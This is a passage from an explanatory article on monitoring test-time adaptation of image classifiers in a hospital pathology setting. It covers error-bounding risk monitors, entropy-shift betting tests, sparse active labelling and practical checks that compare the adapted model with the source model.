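The developer can measure only the share of new data that is flagged. The monitor replaces the other two terms with the share of labelled source data that was flagged but predicted correctly. If the monitor flags 40% of new patches, and 8% of source patches were flagged but predicted correctly, the lower bound on the error is 32%.

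This bound holds only if the share of answers on the new data that are flagged but right, minus the share that are unflagged but wrong, is no more than the 8%. If 15% of new patches are flagged but right and 10% are unflagged but wrong, the difference is 5 points, the true error is 35%, and the bound holds. If only 2% are unflagged but wrong, the difference is 13 points, the true error is 27%, and the bound is too high.

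The full method also allows for sampling error, using bounds that hold at every point in the stream at once. The developer can therefore check after each batch and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm within a chosen limit. Schirmer and colleagues set this limit at 20% in their experiments.

That guarantee depends on the condition above, which nobody can verify without labels from the new data. It also assumes independent inputs, and patches from the same slide are not independent. It covers only false alarms. If the model becomes confidently wrong, more of its errors go unflagged, which makes the bound too low and may delay or prevent the alarm.

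The monitor nevertheless did well in tests. To allow for the model's growing confidence, it used 1,000 labelled source examples to reset its threshold after each update. Under severe noise on ImageNet, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for each adaptation method, and it raised none on ordinary images. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by setting Tent's learning rate very high. Under severe shifts, it failed for methods that adapt only the final layer, until the researchers made it track distance to the nearest class prototype instead of uncertainty.

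Because the monitor tracks the average error since deployment, it can be slow to react to a late failure. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 40%. Even if the monitor measured every error exactly, the average would take another 200 batches to reach 15%.

An alarm also does not show that adaptation caused the problem. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the noise, the unadapted model crossed the error limit before Tent did. Switching back to the unadapted model after Tent's alarm would have made the predictions worse.

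Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a test that works like a series of bets. In a simple version, the developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that each new prediction's entropy will be above the median for the source data. If the distribution of entropies hasn't changed, the developer wins half the time, so the bets are fair and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore strong evidence of a change. If a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, and 70% of new predictions are above the median, the money reaches 20 units after about 50 inputs.

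The test detects a change in entropy, which, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, may or may not come with a drop in accuracy. At a hospital with more borderline cases, the model's predictions would have higher entropy even if it handled each kind of case as well as before. If healthy and tumour tissue had exchanged colours, accuracy could fall while entropy stayed the same.

### Buying a few labels

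Experts can often label a few inputs, even if labelling them all would cost too much. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) adds an occasional label to entropy minimisation. It requests a label when a batch contains more confident predictions than most of the recent batches. It then picks the image where the current model's prediction differs most from that of a running average of past models, because the model's answer there is still changing.

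An average of 0.2 labels per batch of 64, or one label for every 320 images, was enough to lower a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 53.9%. On another test set, a vision transformer's error fell from 66.8% to 59.1%. Labelling one image in 60% of the batches worked nearly as well as labelling one in every batch. The gains shrank sharply when labels came late, which could be a problem for a hospital where a pathologist takes days to review a slide.

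These labels train the model but do not fairly measure its accuracy, because the method picks unusual images from favourable batches. The hospital would need to label some randomly chosen patches to find out whether adaptation is helping.

It can save effort by labelling only patches on which the source and adapted models disagree, since the others do not affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of patches, and a pathologist labels 100 of these at random. With two classes, exactly one model is right each time. If the adapted model is right on 65 patches and the source model on 35, the estimated gain is

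$$0.20\times(0.65-0.35)=6\text{ percentage points},$$

with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Labelling 100 patches from the whole stream would give a standard error of about 4.4.

### Checks before and during adaptation

Before adapting, a hospital can test each method on labelled patches from the old hospitals, using the batch size and slide-by-slide order of its own stream. The test should run as long as the model will run between resets, because Tent's accuracy fell by more than half on Cygert and colleagues' longer streams when its settings were wrong. This test can reveal which methods fail on correlated batches, but not how well they will work on images from the new scanner.

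The hospital can also run the source model on its unlabelled slides and check how the predicted classes vary from batch to batch. Long runs of one class are a reason to keep the source model or use a method designed for correlated streams, given Jhawar and Wang's results on grouped images. If a pathologist can label about 100 new patches to compare methods, the comparison should include the unadapted model, which beat most of the tuned methods on DomainNet-126.

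The most useful precaution during adaptation is to run the source model alongside the adapted one and store both sets of predictions. If the two disagree on a growing share of inputs, adaptation is changing more predictions, and labelling a random sample of the disagreements shows whether the changes are improvements. Falling entropy is not evidence that adaptation is helping.

A sudden rise in the share of tumour predictions could mean that the model has collapsed or that the patients are sicker, so the hospital needs labels before any automatic correction. The same is true of an alarm from a risk monitor. The hospital can stop further updates while a pathologist checks some of the cases where the source and adapted models disagree, and restore the source model only if it proves more accurate on them.
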